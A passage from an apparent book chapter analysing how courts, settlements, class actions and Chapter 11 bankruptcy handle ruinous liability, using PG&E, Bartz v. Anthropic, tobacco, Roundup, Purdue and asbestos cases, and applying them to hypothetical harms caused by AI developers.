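PG&E's equipment continued to start wildfires during the company's five years of probation. The Zogg Fire in 2020 killed four people, and the Dixie Fire in 2021 burned nearly a million acres. When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup called PG&E "a continuing menace to California". He wrote that it had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, killing 113 people and burning nearly 24,000 buildings.

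The results have been better since then. PG&E raised its wildfire spending to several times its level before the Camp Fire, and in 2021 it began using settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second when something touches a line. It reported that in 2022 these settings reduced fires started by the affected lines by about two-thirds from the 2018–2020 average, and that its equipment started no major fires in 2023 or 2024. The settings cost far less than burying the lines, but they caused more power cuts for customers.

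It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from liability. The bankruptcy, the new managers, the probation and the stricter regulation all arrived within about three years, and the weather also changed. Nobody has compared PG&E with a similar utility that did not face these pressures, as Boomhower compared Texas drillers before and after they had to buy bonds. Losing most of its value seems not to have been enough by itself to make the company safe, since the Dixie Fire came a year after it left bankruptcy. Customers have also paid for most of the extra safety spending through higher rates, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much safety owners would buy with their own money.

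San Diego Gas & Electric is a more encouraging example. After its equipment started major fires in 2007, it faced claims of more than $2 billion, most of which insurance and other companies covered. It built a dense network of weather stations and began cutting power in dangerous winds years before its rivals did, and its lines have not started a major fire since. It did much of this before it knew whether its shareholders or its customers would pay the remaining $379 million.

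Hawaiian Electric knew about PG&E's bankruptcy and said publicly in 2019 that it needed to reduce wildfire risk, but it spent less than $245,000 on wildfire projects on Maui from 2019 to 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Seeing another utility lose most of its value did not lead the company to buy even fairly cheap precautions.

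## Class actions and settlements in mass litigation

PG&E and Hawaiian Electric agreed to settle before any jury had determined the total damages from their fires. Most companies that have injured thousands of people also settle, so judges seldom have to decide whether to enforce a ruinous judgment. The size of a settlement still depends on what each side thinks a judge would have done.

### The bargaining range

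Plaintiffs should accept any offer larger than what they expect to win at trial minus their trial costs. A defendant should be willing to pay up to what it expects to lose at trial plus the trial costs it would avoid. The gap between those two figures is called the bargaining range, and any settlement within it leaves both sides better off than a trial.

Suppose a developer's model has caused $200 billion in harm. The victims have an even chance of winning at trial, and a trial would cost each side $100 million.

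| What happens if the victims win | Least they would accept | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| They collect the full $200 billion | $99.9 billion | $100.1 billion |
| They collect $50 billion, which is all the developer has | $24.9 billion | $25.1 billion |
| The developer loses its $50 billion, but its collapse destroys $20 billion of that | $14.9 billion | $25.1 billion |
| The court stops at $10 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion |

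The harm and the evidence are the same in every row. A developer with only $50 billion pays about a quarter of what a richer one would. Victims may accept even less to keep the developer in business if its collapse would destroy money they could collect. If both sides expect the judge to award no more than $10 billion, the developer pays about $5 billion.

Fear of ruin can also raise settlement amounts. If a claim has a 2% chance of costing the developer $50 billion, its expected loss is $1 billion. Executives who would lose their jobs and shares in a collapse might still settle for $2 billion to avoid that risk. The plaintiffs' lawyers also have reason to avoid a trial, since they usually work for a share of the winnings and get nothing if they lose. The threat of ruin therefore tends to make weak claims settle for more than their expected loss and strong claims for less.

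### How courts group thousands of claims

The result of a class action binds every class member who does not opt out. Before certifying a class that seeks damages, a federal judge must find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from member to member, and that one case would work better than many.

This test suits claims over a single act that affected everyone alike, but it is hard to meet for personal injuries. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos because their exposures, illnesses and applicable state laws varied too much. Victims of a computer worm could face the same problem, since a hospital that cancelled operations would have very different losses from a shop that lost a day's sales.

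Most federal injury claims go into multidistrict litigation. Since 1968 a panel of judges has had the power to send cases with common facts to one judge, who handles everything before trial. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. The cases are supposed to return to their home courts for trial, but few do, because most settle first. California's state courts have a similar procedure, and the San Francisco court used it to group the ChatGPT cases.

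In mass litigation, the judge often holds a few test trials, known as bellwethers. Each verdict binds only the parties to that trial, but both sides use the results to value the other claims. If plaintiffs win half the test trials and the winners receive $500,000 on average, 20,000 similar claims are worth about $250,000 each, or $5 billion in total. A company can plan for an estimate like this more easily than for a single jury deciding all 20,000 claims.

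### Judge Posner's objection

Judge Richard Posner made the classic argument against deciding mass claims in a single trial in *Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995). In the early 1980s, drug companies sold blood-clotting products that infected thousands of hemophiliacs with HIV. About 300 suits were under way, and the companies had won 12 of the first 13 trials. A federal trial judge nonetheless certified a nationwide class to decide whether the companies had been negligent.

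Posner estimated that if the companies went on winning most of the individual trials, they might lose 25 cases at $5 million each, or $125 million. If they lost a class trial, perhaps 5,000 people could claim against them, for a total of $25 billion and probable bankruptcy. He thought few companies would "roll these dice", and he called the resulting deals "blackmail settlements", a term he took from an earlier judge. He preferred to let many juries in different states reach their own verdicts rather than leave a whole industry's fate to six jurors. He also objected that the trial judge would have had to blend the negligence laws of 50 states. The appeals court decertified the class by two votes to one.

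Part of Posner's contrast comes from counting different numbers of victims. If the class had the one in 13 chance of winning that the trial record suggested, its expected award would be $25 billion divided by 13, or about $1.9 billion. If the same 5,000 people sued separately and won at that rate, about 385 of them would collect $5 million each, for about the same total. Posner's figure of $125 million is much lower mainly because it leaves out thousands of people who had not sued.

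The class trial mainly added risk, which judges can reduce without abandoning the class. In 2000, the law professors Bruce Hay and David Rosenberg proposed that several juries hear the same class claim and that the court average their verdicts.

Another reply is that some pressure to settle is legitimate. A company that has injured 5,000 people should face the pressure of 5,000 claims, and it won't if most victims can't afford to sue on their own. It is hard to tell that pressure apart from the fear of a freak verdict. The 12 defense wins gave Posner some evidence of that fear, but a judge usually has to rule on certification before any trials.

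The companies still faced liability after the class ended. In 1997 they agreed to pay about $660 million to more than 6,000 infected people, or roughly $100,000 each. The total was about five times Posner's estimate, but the payment per person was only about a quarter of the $385,000 that an average victim could have expected on his assumptions.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic later made much the same objection as those drug companies. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued it in August 2024 over the books it had collected to develop its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. He found in his *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies from one pirate library and two million from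 another, knowing that both were pirated.

On July 17 Alsup certified a class of the books' copyright owners. His *Order on Class Certification* includes a message from a co-founder who saw that the second library was ready to download and told coworkers that it was "just in time!" The message would have hurt Anthropic in front of a jury.

Copyright owners can claim statutory damages for each infringed work instead of proving their losses. The amount is normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, but a jury can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, so what the defendant knew can greatly affect the damages.

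A week after the certification, Anthropic asked Alsup to pause the case, arguing in its *Motion to Stay* (2025) that a trial four months away exposed it to "potentially billions of dollars in liability". He refused. Anthropic then petitioned the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the class certification. By then it was warning of "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages", Law360 reported. It also complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

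The companies in Posner's case needed an extraordinary order to get an early review, but since 1998 Rule 23(f) has let appeals courts hear petitions for early review of class certification. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic filed Rule 23(f) petition to appeal Judge Alsup's class certification* (2025) shows that a petition does not stop the trial unless a judge orders a pause. Anthropic thought the court might take three months to answer, which would have put the answer close to the December 1 trial date.

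#### The warnings of ruin

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, and four other industry groups argued in a brief to the appeals court that the class threatened the whole AI industry. They calculated that the maximum damages for seven million works would exceed Switzerland's annual economic output, and predicted that investors would avoid AI companies.

The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, estimated Anthropic's maximum copyright damages at over $1 trillion, when investors had recently valued the company at $61.5 billion. The total would be $166 billion at the average award in past copyright cases, $23,848, and nearly $4 billion even at the minimum award. The foundation added that the Defense Department was testing Anthropic's models and might have to depend on foreign suppliers if lawsuits ruined American ones.

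It also cited research in which 78% of certified class actions settled, compared with 15% of cases that courts never certified. The difference does not prove that the settlements were unfair, because judges are more likely to certify stronger cases, and plaintiffs who fail to get a class certified often have too little at stake to continue.

JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reports that Alsup had already relied on Ninth Circuit precedent to reject the size of the damages as a reason to deny class certification. TechNet and its allies conceded that enormous damages do not necessarily defeat certification.

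The warnings also exaggerated the danger. Seven million was the number of files Anthropic had downloaded, including duplicates and many books outside the class, which covered only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. The final list had 482,460 works. A jury could have awarded at most $72.4 billion for them, about a fourteenth of the trillion dollars in the foundation's brief. Judges should therefore ask for a count of the valid claims before giving any weight to a prediction of ruin.

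#### The price

The two sides signed a preliminary agreement in August 2025, while the petition was pending. Anthropic then asked the appeals court to put the petition on hold, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025). No appeals court ruled on the class or on the warnings of ruin, as TechNet had predicted.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up claims over its past copying of the listed books but kept any claims about what its models write. The next table compares the payment with what a jury could have awarded for the same works.

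| | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Average award in past cases | $23,848 | $11.5 billion |
| Maximum if not willful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum if willful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was about 2% of the maximum award and four times the minimum, which is the most common award in copyright cases. Whether the authors did well depends on what a jury would have awarded. The messages about piracy made a high award more likely. In 2019 a Virginia jury awarded about $100,000 for each of some 10,000 songs against the internet provider Cox, though an appeals court later threw out that award.

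If the authors expected an average award, the $1.5 billion settlement was a good deal only if they put their chance of collecting that award below about 13%. That seems low, since Judge Alsup thought they had a strong case on the downloading. They may have expected the jury to make a modest award, or judges to decertify the class or reduce the award.

Anthropic's finances did not require the authors to settle for so little. It had just raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation, so it could probably have raised another $11.5 billion by selling more shares. Only a verdict near the maximum would have threatened its survival, although Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* described bankruptcy as a possible result of losing at trial.

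#### Approval and payment

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, granted final approval on July 20, 2026, and explained her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

Many authors had objected that the settlement was too low. Martínez-Olguín replied that a verdict of several billion dollars would have been risky too, because judges have suggested that huge fixed damages for a large class may violate the constitutional right to due process. She also listed changes in a defendant's finances among the risks of going to trial. In effect, she accepted a smaller settlement partly because courts might not have enforced a larger verdict. But the due process concern is about damages far out of proportion to the harm, so it would protect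 a rich defendant as well as a fragile one.

Class members were much less unhappy with the Anthropic settlement than the objections suggest. By April 2026 they had claimed 91.3% of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out by the deadline. At $150,000 per work, those owners could win about $270 million, which Anthropic could easily pay. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

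Judge Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. They had first asked for $300 million for work that she valued at $27 million at their normal hourly rates. The chance to earn about 11 times those rates gave them much to lose from a trial and less to gain from holding out for a larger settlement.

After fees, each claimed work is worth about $3,127, which publishers often split equally with the author. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reported that some authors called the sum small compensation for the threat they see in AI. In August three law firms and a class member filed appeals, mostly over fees. The first payments, $2,203.56 a work, reached authors in the last week of November, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026).

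After its share sale that month, Anthropic could have paid even the $72.4 billion maximum and stayed in business. The authors had settled when Anthropic was far smaller, and the later change in its finances would have helped them.

### When plaintiffs need the defendant to survive

The settlement also made the authors Anthropic's creditors. The company was to pay in four installments, the last due in 2027, so the class would have lost money if Anthropic had failed before then. The agreement made the final $450 million due early if Anthropic raised enough money. Its share sale triggered that clause, and Faisal puts the new deadline at about December 19, 2026. Investors' demand for Anthropic's shares therefore left every author with a claim slightly better off.

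The 1998 tobacco settlement created the same interest on a much larger scale. Forty-six states gave up their claims to recover the cost of treating sick smokers from cigarette makers. The other four had already settled separately. TechNet cites an estimate that the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years. The money went to the states, and smokers kept their right to sue. The states receive less when the companies sell fewer cigarettes, and many have borrowed against the future payments.

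In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion in *Price v. Philip Morris* for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. The company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. It said it could not post that much, might have to file for bankruptcy, and could not make a payment of about $2.6 billion due to the states in April.

Attorneys general from more than 30 states then asked the court to lower the bond, even though they had accused Philip Morris of deceiving the public for decades, much as the plaintiffs had. Byron accepted $800 million in cash and a $6 billion note from the company's parent. In 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that federal regulators had allowed the company to use the word "light".

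The attorneys general backed a lower bond to protect their taxpayers, and it did not reduce what Philip Morris owed. Their position is still a warning for the states now suing OpenAI. If those states settle for payments over ten years, they will have a reason to side with OpenAI when an injured family wins a large verdict. They could avoid this by taking a smaller sum up front or by requiring OpenAI to buy a guarantee from an insurer.

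### The $145 billion verdict

In 2000, a Miami jury awarded about $145 billion in punitive damages against the cigarette makers in *Engle v. Liggett*, a class action for Florida smokers. It was then the largest punitive award in American history. The Florida Supreme Court struck it down in 2006, holding that the jury should not have set punitive damages before anyone knew what the companies owed the class in compensation. The court also found the award excessive because it would bankrupt some of the companies, and Florida law does not allow punitive damages to bankrupt a defendant.

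In Engle v. Liggett Group, the Florida Supreme Court openly limited the punitive damages that tobacco companies could face, but left in place their duty to pay compensation. The court also ended the class for future proceedings but kept several of the jury's findings, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that the companies had hidden its dangers. Smokers could rely on those findings if they sued individually within a year.

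Fewer than 10,000 people from a class of perhaps 700,000 sued individually. The punitive award had come to about $207,000 per class member. In 2015 the companies settled some 400 of the individual cases in federal court for $100 million, or about $250,000 each. Those who sued thus got roughly what the jury had awarded per member. Breaking up the class protected the companies much more by reducing the number of claims than by reducing what each smoker could win.

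### Roundup and the threat to stop selling

Companies sometimes warn that liability will drive a useful product off the market. Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, warned of this with Roundup, a weed killer that many American farmers rely on. Tens of thousands of people say that its active ingredient, glyphosate, gave them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a type of cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer.

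After Monsanto lost the first three trials, Bayer agreed in 2020 to pay up to $10.9 billion, mostly to settle about three-quarters of some 125,000 claims. Part of the money was for people who might fall ill later. In 2021 Judge Vince Chhabria, who later decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, rejected a revised plan for them because it gave them too little in return for the rights they would lose. People kept filing new claims.

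In 2023, Bayer began replacing glyphosate in its American home and garden products, whose users had brought most of the claims. It said it did this because of the lawsuits, not for safety reasons. It kept selling glyphosate to farmers, who buy far more of it.

In spring 2025 Bayer said it might stop selling glyphosate to farmers as well unless it got relief from the litigation. This was more believable than most such threats because Bayer was the only company making glyphosate in the United States. But the threat did not deter juries, and in March 2025 one in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion to a single man.

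Bayer kept selling Roundup, asked Congress for protection and took a much smaller case to the Supreme Court, in which a Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because Bayer's subsidiary Monsanto had not warned him about the risk of cancer. In February 2026, before the justices heard the appeal, Monsanto offered up to $7.25 billion, spread over as long as 21 years, to settle present and future claims. The offer insured both sides, because victims who accepted could still claim money from the settlement if the justices ruled for Monsanto, and Monsanto would have limited what it owed if they ruled for Durnell.

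On June 25 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026), reversing the Missouri judgment and returning the case to the state court. The Court held that federal pesticide law blocks a claim over a missing cancer warning when the EPA has approved the label without one, according to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Before the ruling, experts expected that a win for Monsanto could greatly reduce its liability in tens of thousands of other cases, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

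The threat to leave the market does not seem to have decided the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion relies on the wording of the statute, which forbids states to add to federal labeling requirements. He mentioned that the opposite reading would expose manufacturers to "potentially massive tort liability" for following the EPA's instructions, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, but his concern there was punishing companies for obeying the law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that Durnell's claim matched what federal law already required.

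An AI developer could not use the same defense today, because no federal agency approves warnings on AI models. The ruling also leaves room for claims that do not depend on a label. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that the same statute does not block suits over a pesticide's design.

### Did the settlements deter?

In hindsight, buying the books looks cheaper for Anthropic than pirating them. Seven million copies at $20 each would have cost about $140 million, less than a tenth of the $1.5 billion settlement. On those figures, buying has the lower expected cost for any developer that puts its chance of paying a similar settlement above about 9%. The rest of Anthropic's conduct remains legal, as its deputy general counsel stressed in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Historic $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Gets Judge’s OK*, because Alsup's ruling that training is fair use still stands.

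But Anthropic made the decision in 2021, when it was a few months old and had raised $124 million. It did not have $1.5 billion to lose, and buying the books would have used up all its money. If the models succeeded, it could afford a settlement later, and if they failed, the authors would have had little to collect. Because of this judgment-proof problem, a large settlement may do more to deter today's rich developers than the next startup. It does make lawsuits against other developers more attractive, and Faisal reports that in November 2026 another group of authors sued six AI companies over the same pirate libraries.

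The tobacco settlement reduced smoking more clearly than it reduced wrongdoing. The largest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack within days of signing, so smokers paid much of the bill. Higher prices discourage smoking, and the settlement banned cartoon advertising and most billboards. The share of American adults who smoke has since fallen by about half, though taxes and smoking bans contributed too. Yet in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for 50 years and would probably continue. When payments are linked to future sales, an honest company pays as much as a dishonest one with the same sales, so the payments give neither a reason to be more truthful.

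The cigarette makers that settled could pass on the cost because nearly all of their competitors had to pay as well. States passed laws requiring companies outside the settlement to set aside similar sums. If OpenAI settled alone, it could not pass on the cost.

Bayer changed what it sold, which is better evidence of deterrence than a payment. It stopped selling glyphosate where lawsuits were costly relative to sales and kept selling it where sales were worth more. Liability should work this way if glyphosate causes cancer. If the EPA is right that it probably does not, the lawsuits drove a safe product out of the home-garden market and cost Bayer more than $10 billion for harm it did not cause.

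## Bankruptcy: collecting from a company without closing it

Bayer could pay for its Roundup settlements out of its other businesses, but a developer that owed more than it could pay would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Chapter 11 is the best answer to a judge who worries that a large judgment would close the company. The judge in the hypothetical worm case could enter the whole trillion-dollar judgment, and a bankruptcy court could then transfer ownership of the company to the victims and its other creditors while hospitals and banks kept using the models.

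### How Chapter 11 works

A bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors from suing the company over old debts, seizing its property or enforcing judgments against it. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.5 billion for wrecking its deal to buy part of Getty Oil. Texaco could not post a bond of that size to hold off collection while it appealed, so it filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Its filling stations stayed open, and a year later it paid Pennzoil $3 billion and left bankruptcy.

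The managers normally stay in charge. A court can replace them with a trustee if it finds fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, but it seldom does, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Chapter 11*. The company pays its new bills as they fall due. If it needs cash, it can offer a new lender the right to collect ahead of older creditors.

The court also has to work out what the company owes. Trying every injury claim could take decades, so a judge may estimate the total to decide whether a repayment plan is workable.

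Creditors collect in order of priority. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value. The costs of the case and of running the business since the filing are paid next, along with certain debts such as recent wages and taxes. Suppliers and accident victims share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders come last.

Suppose a developer's business is worth $60 billion if it keeps running and $20 billion if it closes and sells its assets piecemeal. Ignoring the costs of the case, the creditors would collect these amounts:

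| | Claim | Business keeps running | Business closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders with collateral | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Suppliers | $50 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Victims | $200 billion | $40 billion | $8 billion |
| Shareholders | – | $0 | $0 |

The victims collect five times as much if the business survives, so they have the same interest in its survival as its customers do.

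The company proposes a plan that sorts creditors into classes. For the first 120 days, which the court can extend to 18 months, only the company may propose a plan. A class accepts if more than half of its voters say yes and those creditors hold at least two-thirds of the voting claims by value. The plan can cancel the old shares and issue new ones to the creditors, who then own the company. Once the judge confirms the plan, the company owes its old creditors only what the plan promises, except that it still owes debts to governments for money obtained by fraud. That exception might help the states now suing OpenAI for deception.

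A judge can impose a plan on a class that votes no, but only if nobody ranking below that class receives anything. PG&E's old shareholders kept part of the company because the fire victims voted for a plan that allowed it. Armstrong, a flooring maker with heavy asbestos liabilities, proposed giving its shareholders rights to buy new stock worth $35 million to $40 million. Its asbestos victims, who would have recovered about 20% of an estimated $3.146 billion in claims, were willing to accept this. Another class of creditors voted no, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to confirm the plan.

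### Asbestos and the Dalkon Shield

Johns-Manville, once the largest American producer of asbestos, filed for Chapter 11 in August 1982. Its plan set up a trust to pay victims, with funding that included $615 million from insurers, 24 million new shares, 24 yearly payments of $75 million and up to a fifth of the company's earnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Some shareholders complained that the plan was unfair to them, and some victims objected that they could sue only the trust. Knapp (1987), in *In Re Johns-Manville Corp*, upheld the plan against both groups.

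By December 1992 the trust owned 80% of the stock, according to JM Retirees (1993), an association of former employees. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, later offered $13 a share for the whole business, including the 76% the trust still held (JM Retirees, 2001). The sale went through, and Johns Manville still makes insulation.

The victims fared much worse than the business. Austern (2002), the trust's general counsel, told a Senate committee that the trust could not begin processing claims until November 1988, six years after the filing. Experts had told the bankruptcy court to expect at most 100,000 claims by 2049, but the trust had received 538,699 by the end of 2001. It soon ran short of money and had to renegotiate its finances under court supervision. It paid 10% of each claim's value from 1995 and 5% from June 2001, according to Lederer (2005). Motley Rice, a law firm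 that represents victims, says the trust has paid over $5 billion to more than a million people.

In 1994 Congress wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law, but only for asbestos cases. The victims' trust must own most of the voting shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Combustion Engineering*. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) found that about 100 companies had by then gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, and that about $37 billion had been set aside in 60 trusts.

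A.H. Robins's bankruptcy turned out better for victims, and much better for shareholders. The company had sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1985. A judge estimated the total claims at $2.475 billion. The drug company American Home Products then bought Robins and paid about that much into a trust. Women waited more than four years for the trust to open, and many accepted a quick payment of $725 or less. But the trust paid its settlements in full and had money left for an extra distribution. Because the estimate also capped what Robins owed, its shareholders received American Home Products stock worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

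### Purdue Pharma

Creditors in a bankruptcy can collect only what the company still has. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, withdrew about $11 billion in the years before Purdue filed in 2019. The withdrawals cut Purdue's total assets by 75%, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* (2024). Mother Jones' *Why the Supreme Court Blew Up the Purdue Opioid Settlement* (2024) reports that about $4.6 billion of the money went to taxes.

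The Sacklers offered to return $4.325 billion, and later up to $6 billion, if the court barred all opioid lawsuits against them, including suits by victims who had not agreed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this 5–4. The majority saw bankruptcy as a bargain in which debtors escape their debts by giving up virtually all their assets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) explains, and the Sacklers wanted the benefit without giving up that much. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw no good reason to believe that victims or governments would ever recover anything without the bar on lawsuits.

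His prediction was wrong. The Sacklers raised their offer to as much as $7 billion, and only people who accept the money give up the right to sue them. The plan took effect on May 1, 2026, and provides about $7.4 billion in cash, including up to $865 million for individual victims, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026). Mulvihill's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) puts the expected payments at $8,000 to $16,000 a person, nearly seven years after the filing. Legal and professional fees have passed $1 billion, more than the individual victims will get in total.

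The Sackler family is paying its settlement over 15 years. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* (2026) lists $1.5 billion at the start, $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in 2029. If the rest arrives in equal yearly amounts until 2041, a $7 billion total is worth about $5 billion today at 7% interest. The family had withdrawn roughly $6.4 billion from Purdue after tax.

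Purdue no longer exists, but its drugs are still on sale. Its business passed to Knoa Pharma, which belongs to a foundation and does not have to maximize profits. A court injunction restricts how Knoa sells opioids, and an independent monitor checks that it complies.

### Johnson & Johnson's attempts

Purdue filed for bankruptcy itself. Johnson & Johnson, which is far richer, tried to get a similar result without filing. Tens of thousands of people say its talcum powder gave them cancer. In 2021 it used a Texas law to split a subsidiary into two companies, assigned the talc liabilities to one of them and put that company into Chapter 11. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because the new company could call on its parent for billions of dollars and so was not in financial distress. A second filing failed the same year.

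In August 2024 Johnson & Johnson moved talc liabilities into another new company, Red River Talc, which filed for bankruptcy about a month later (ElevenFlo, *Red River Talc Bankruptcy*). Johnson & Johnson offered about $9 billion for roughly 90,000 claims, an average of $100,000 each, and also sought protection for hundreds of related entities (Lowenstein Sandler, *J&J Bankruptcy Filing Dismissed*). Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan in March 2025. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) reports that he rejected the argument that, because the plan would pay claims in full, the *Purdue* ruling did not apply. He also criticized the vote for giving thousands of people an "unreasonably short" time, as quoted by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

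This is good evidence that courts will stop a rich company from using bankruptcy to limit what it pays. Alphabet could not easily move its liability for a Gemini disaster into a shell company. But courts across the country have not all reached the same result. Bestwall, which holds the asbestos liabilities of the paper company Georgia-Pacific, has spent more than seven years in a North Carolina bankruptcy that its victims failed to end.

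The ruling also ended the offer to the talc claimants. Johnson & Johnson (2025) said it would return to ordinary courts, where it had won 16 of 17 ovarian cancer trials in 11 years, and reverse about $7 billion it had set aside. After three and a half years of bankruptcy filings, most claimants had received nothing.

### When losing the company deters its owners

In the worked example from the section on incentives, the $5 billion developer bought no precautions because it expected a judge to be lenient for its customers' sake. Under Chapter 11, the owners can lose all $5 billion while the customers keep their service. A developer that expected this would buy the basic safety regime, or the advanced one if courts applied a negligence standard and treated the advanced regime as reasonable care. High legal fees do not weaken this incentive, since deterrence depends on what the owners lose,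 not on what the victims collect.

The incentive is weaker if the owners expect to keep part of the company's value. If a generous settlement let them keep 30% of the company, they would have only $3.5 billion at stake, too little to make the advanced regime worth buying. If they had already withdrawn 75% of its value, as the Sacklers did with Purdue's assets, they would have $1.25 billion left to lose, barely enough to justify the basic regime.

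Courts can reverse some payments a company made before bankruptcy. According to U.S. Courts, the limit is 90 days before the filing for payments to favored creditors and a year for payments to insiders. State laws often reach back further, usually about four years, but mainly for transfers that left the company unable to pay its debts or that were meant to cheat creditors. Frontier developers have so far raised much more from shareholders than they have paid out. Their staff can sell shares, though, so the people who approved a risky release may no longer own much of the company when the harm appears.

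Delay weakened deterrence at Manville too. By Austern's figures, workers who filed claims in 1990 were first exposed to asbestos around the early 1950s, so many of the shareholders who lost their stakes had not owned the company when it did the damage. A computer worm would do its harm quickly enough for the liability to fall on the current owners.

Chapter 11 can raise the enforcement ceiling to the value of the company but no higher, so it cannot fully cover claims larger than that. This ceiling is still far too low to make the developer in the example buy the comprehensive regime.

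### Would an AI developer survive the process?

Manville had factories, and PG&E had power lines that nobody else could replace, but much of an AI developer's value depends on people who can leave. Within days of OpenAI's board firing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. In a bankruptcy, employees' shares would probably become worthless, removing a strong reason to stay.

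Arthur Andersen's clients and staff left within months of its indictment, and the law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf had lost most of its roughly 300 partners by the time it filed for bankruptcy in May 2012, so neither firm had a business left to reorganize. An AI developer would withstand departures better than a law firm, because its customers use software that keeps working when the people who built it resign, and new owners can offer staff new shares. But a model that nobody improves would fall behind competitors within months, and Purdue's bankruptcy took nearly seven years.

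A quick sale is therefore more promising than a long reorganization. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on a Monday in September 2008, and by that Saturday a judge had approved the sale of its North American investment bank to Barclays, which kept thousands of its staff. A bankrupt developer could sell its business within weeks, free of most old claims, and leave the victims to divide the price over the following years. It would first have to disclose known dangers. General Motors sold its main business to a new company in 2009, but in 2016 an appeals court let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company, because the old one had not warned them about a defect it knew or should have known about.

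#### Cash and computing contracts

OpenAI expects to burn an average of $3.75 billion a month this year. One of the largest bankruptcy loans ever made by private lenders, about $8 billion to the chemical company LyondellBasell in 2009, would last OpenAI about two months. But a developer ruined by a judgment might still have most of its cash, because bankruptcy halts collection. OpenAI's $130 billion would last almost three years at the current rate.

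The victims would object to further training because it would use up money they hoped to collect. A bankrupt company needs the court's permission for unusual spending, so a judge might well limit it to serving existing customers. Bankruptcy could therefore pause the development of new models without an order like the one Florida wants. Anthropic, whose operating losses are much smaller, would need less help.

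The developer could keep the computing contracts it needed, since suppliers generally can't cancel just because a customer files for bankruptcy. It could reject the others, leaving those suppliers with claims for their losses. Suppose Anthropic owed victims $1 trillion and rejected all $442 billion of its firm commitments to suppliers. If the suppliers could resell none of the capacity, they would take about 31% of the money available to both groups. If they recovered three-quarters of their losses by reselling it, they would take about 10%. Victims would therefore get more if other developers were short of chips and bought the capacity.

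#### Who gets the weights

A bankruptcy judge has to approve the sale of the model weights and may reject the highest bid for a good reason. The 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with data on about 15 million people, is the closest precedent. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling customers' data without consent. The judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit controlled by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, after the nonprofit promised to keep the company's privacy protections and add others.

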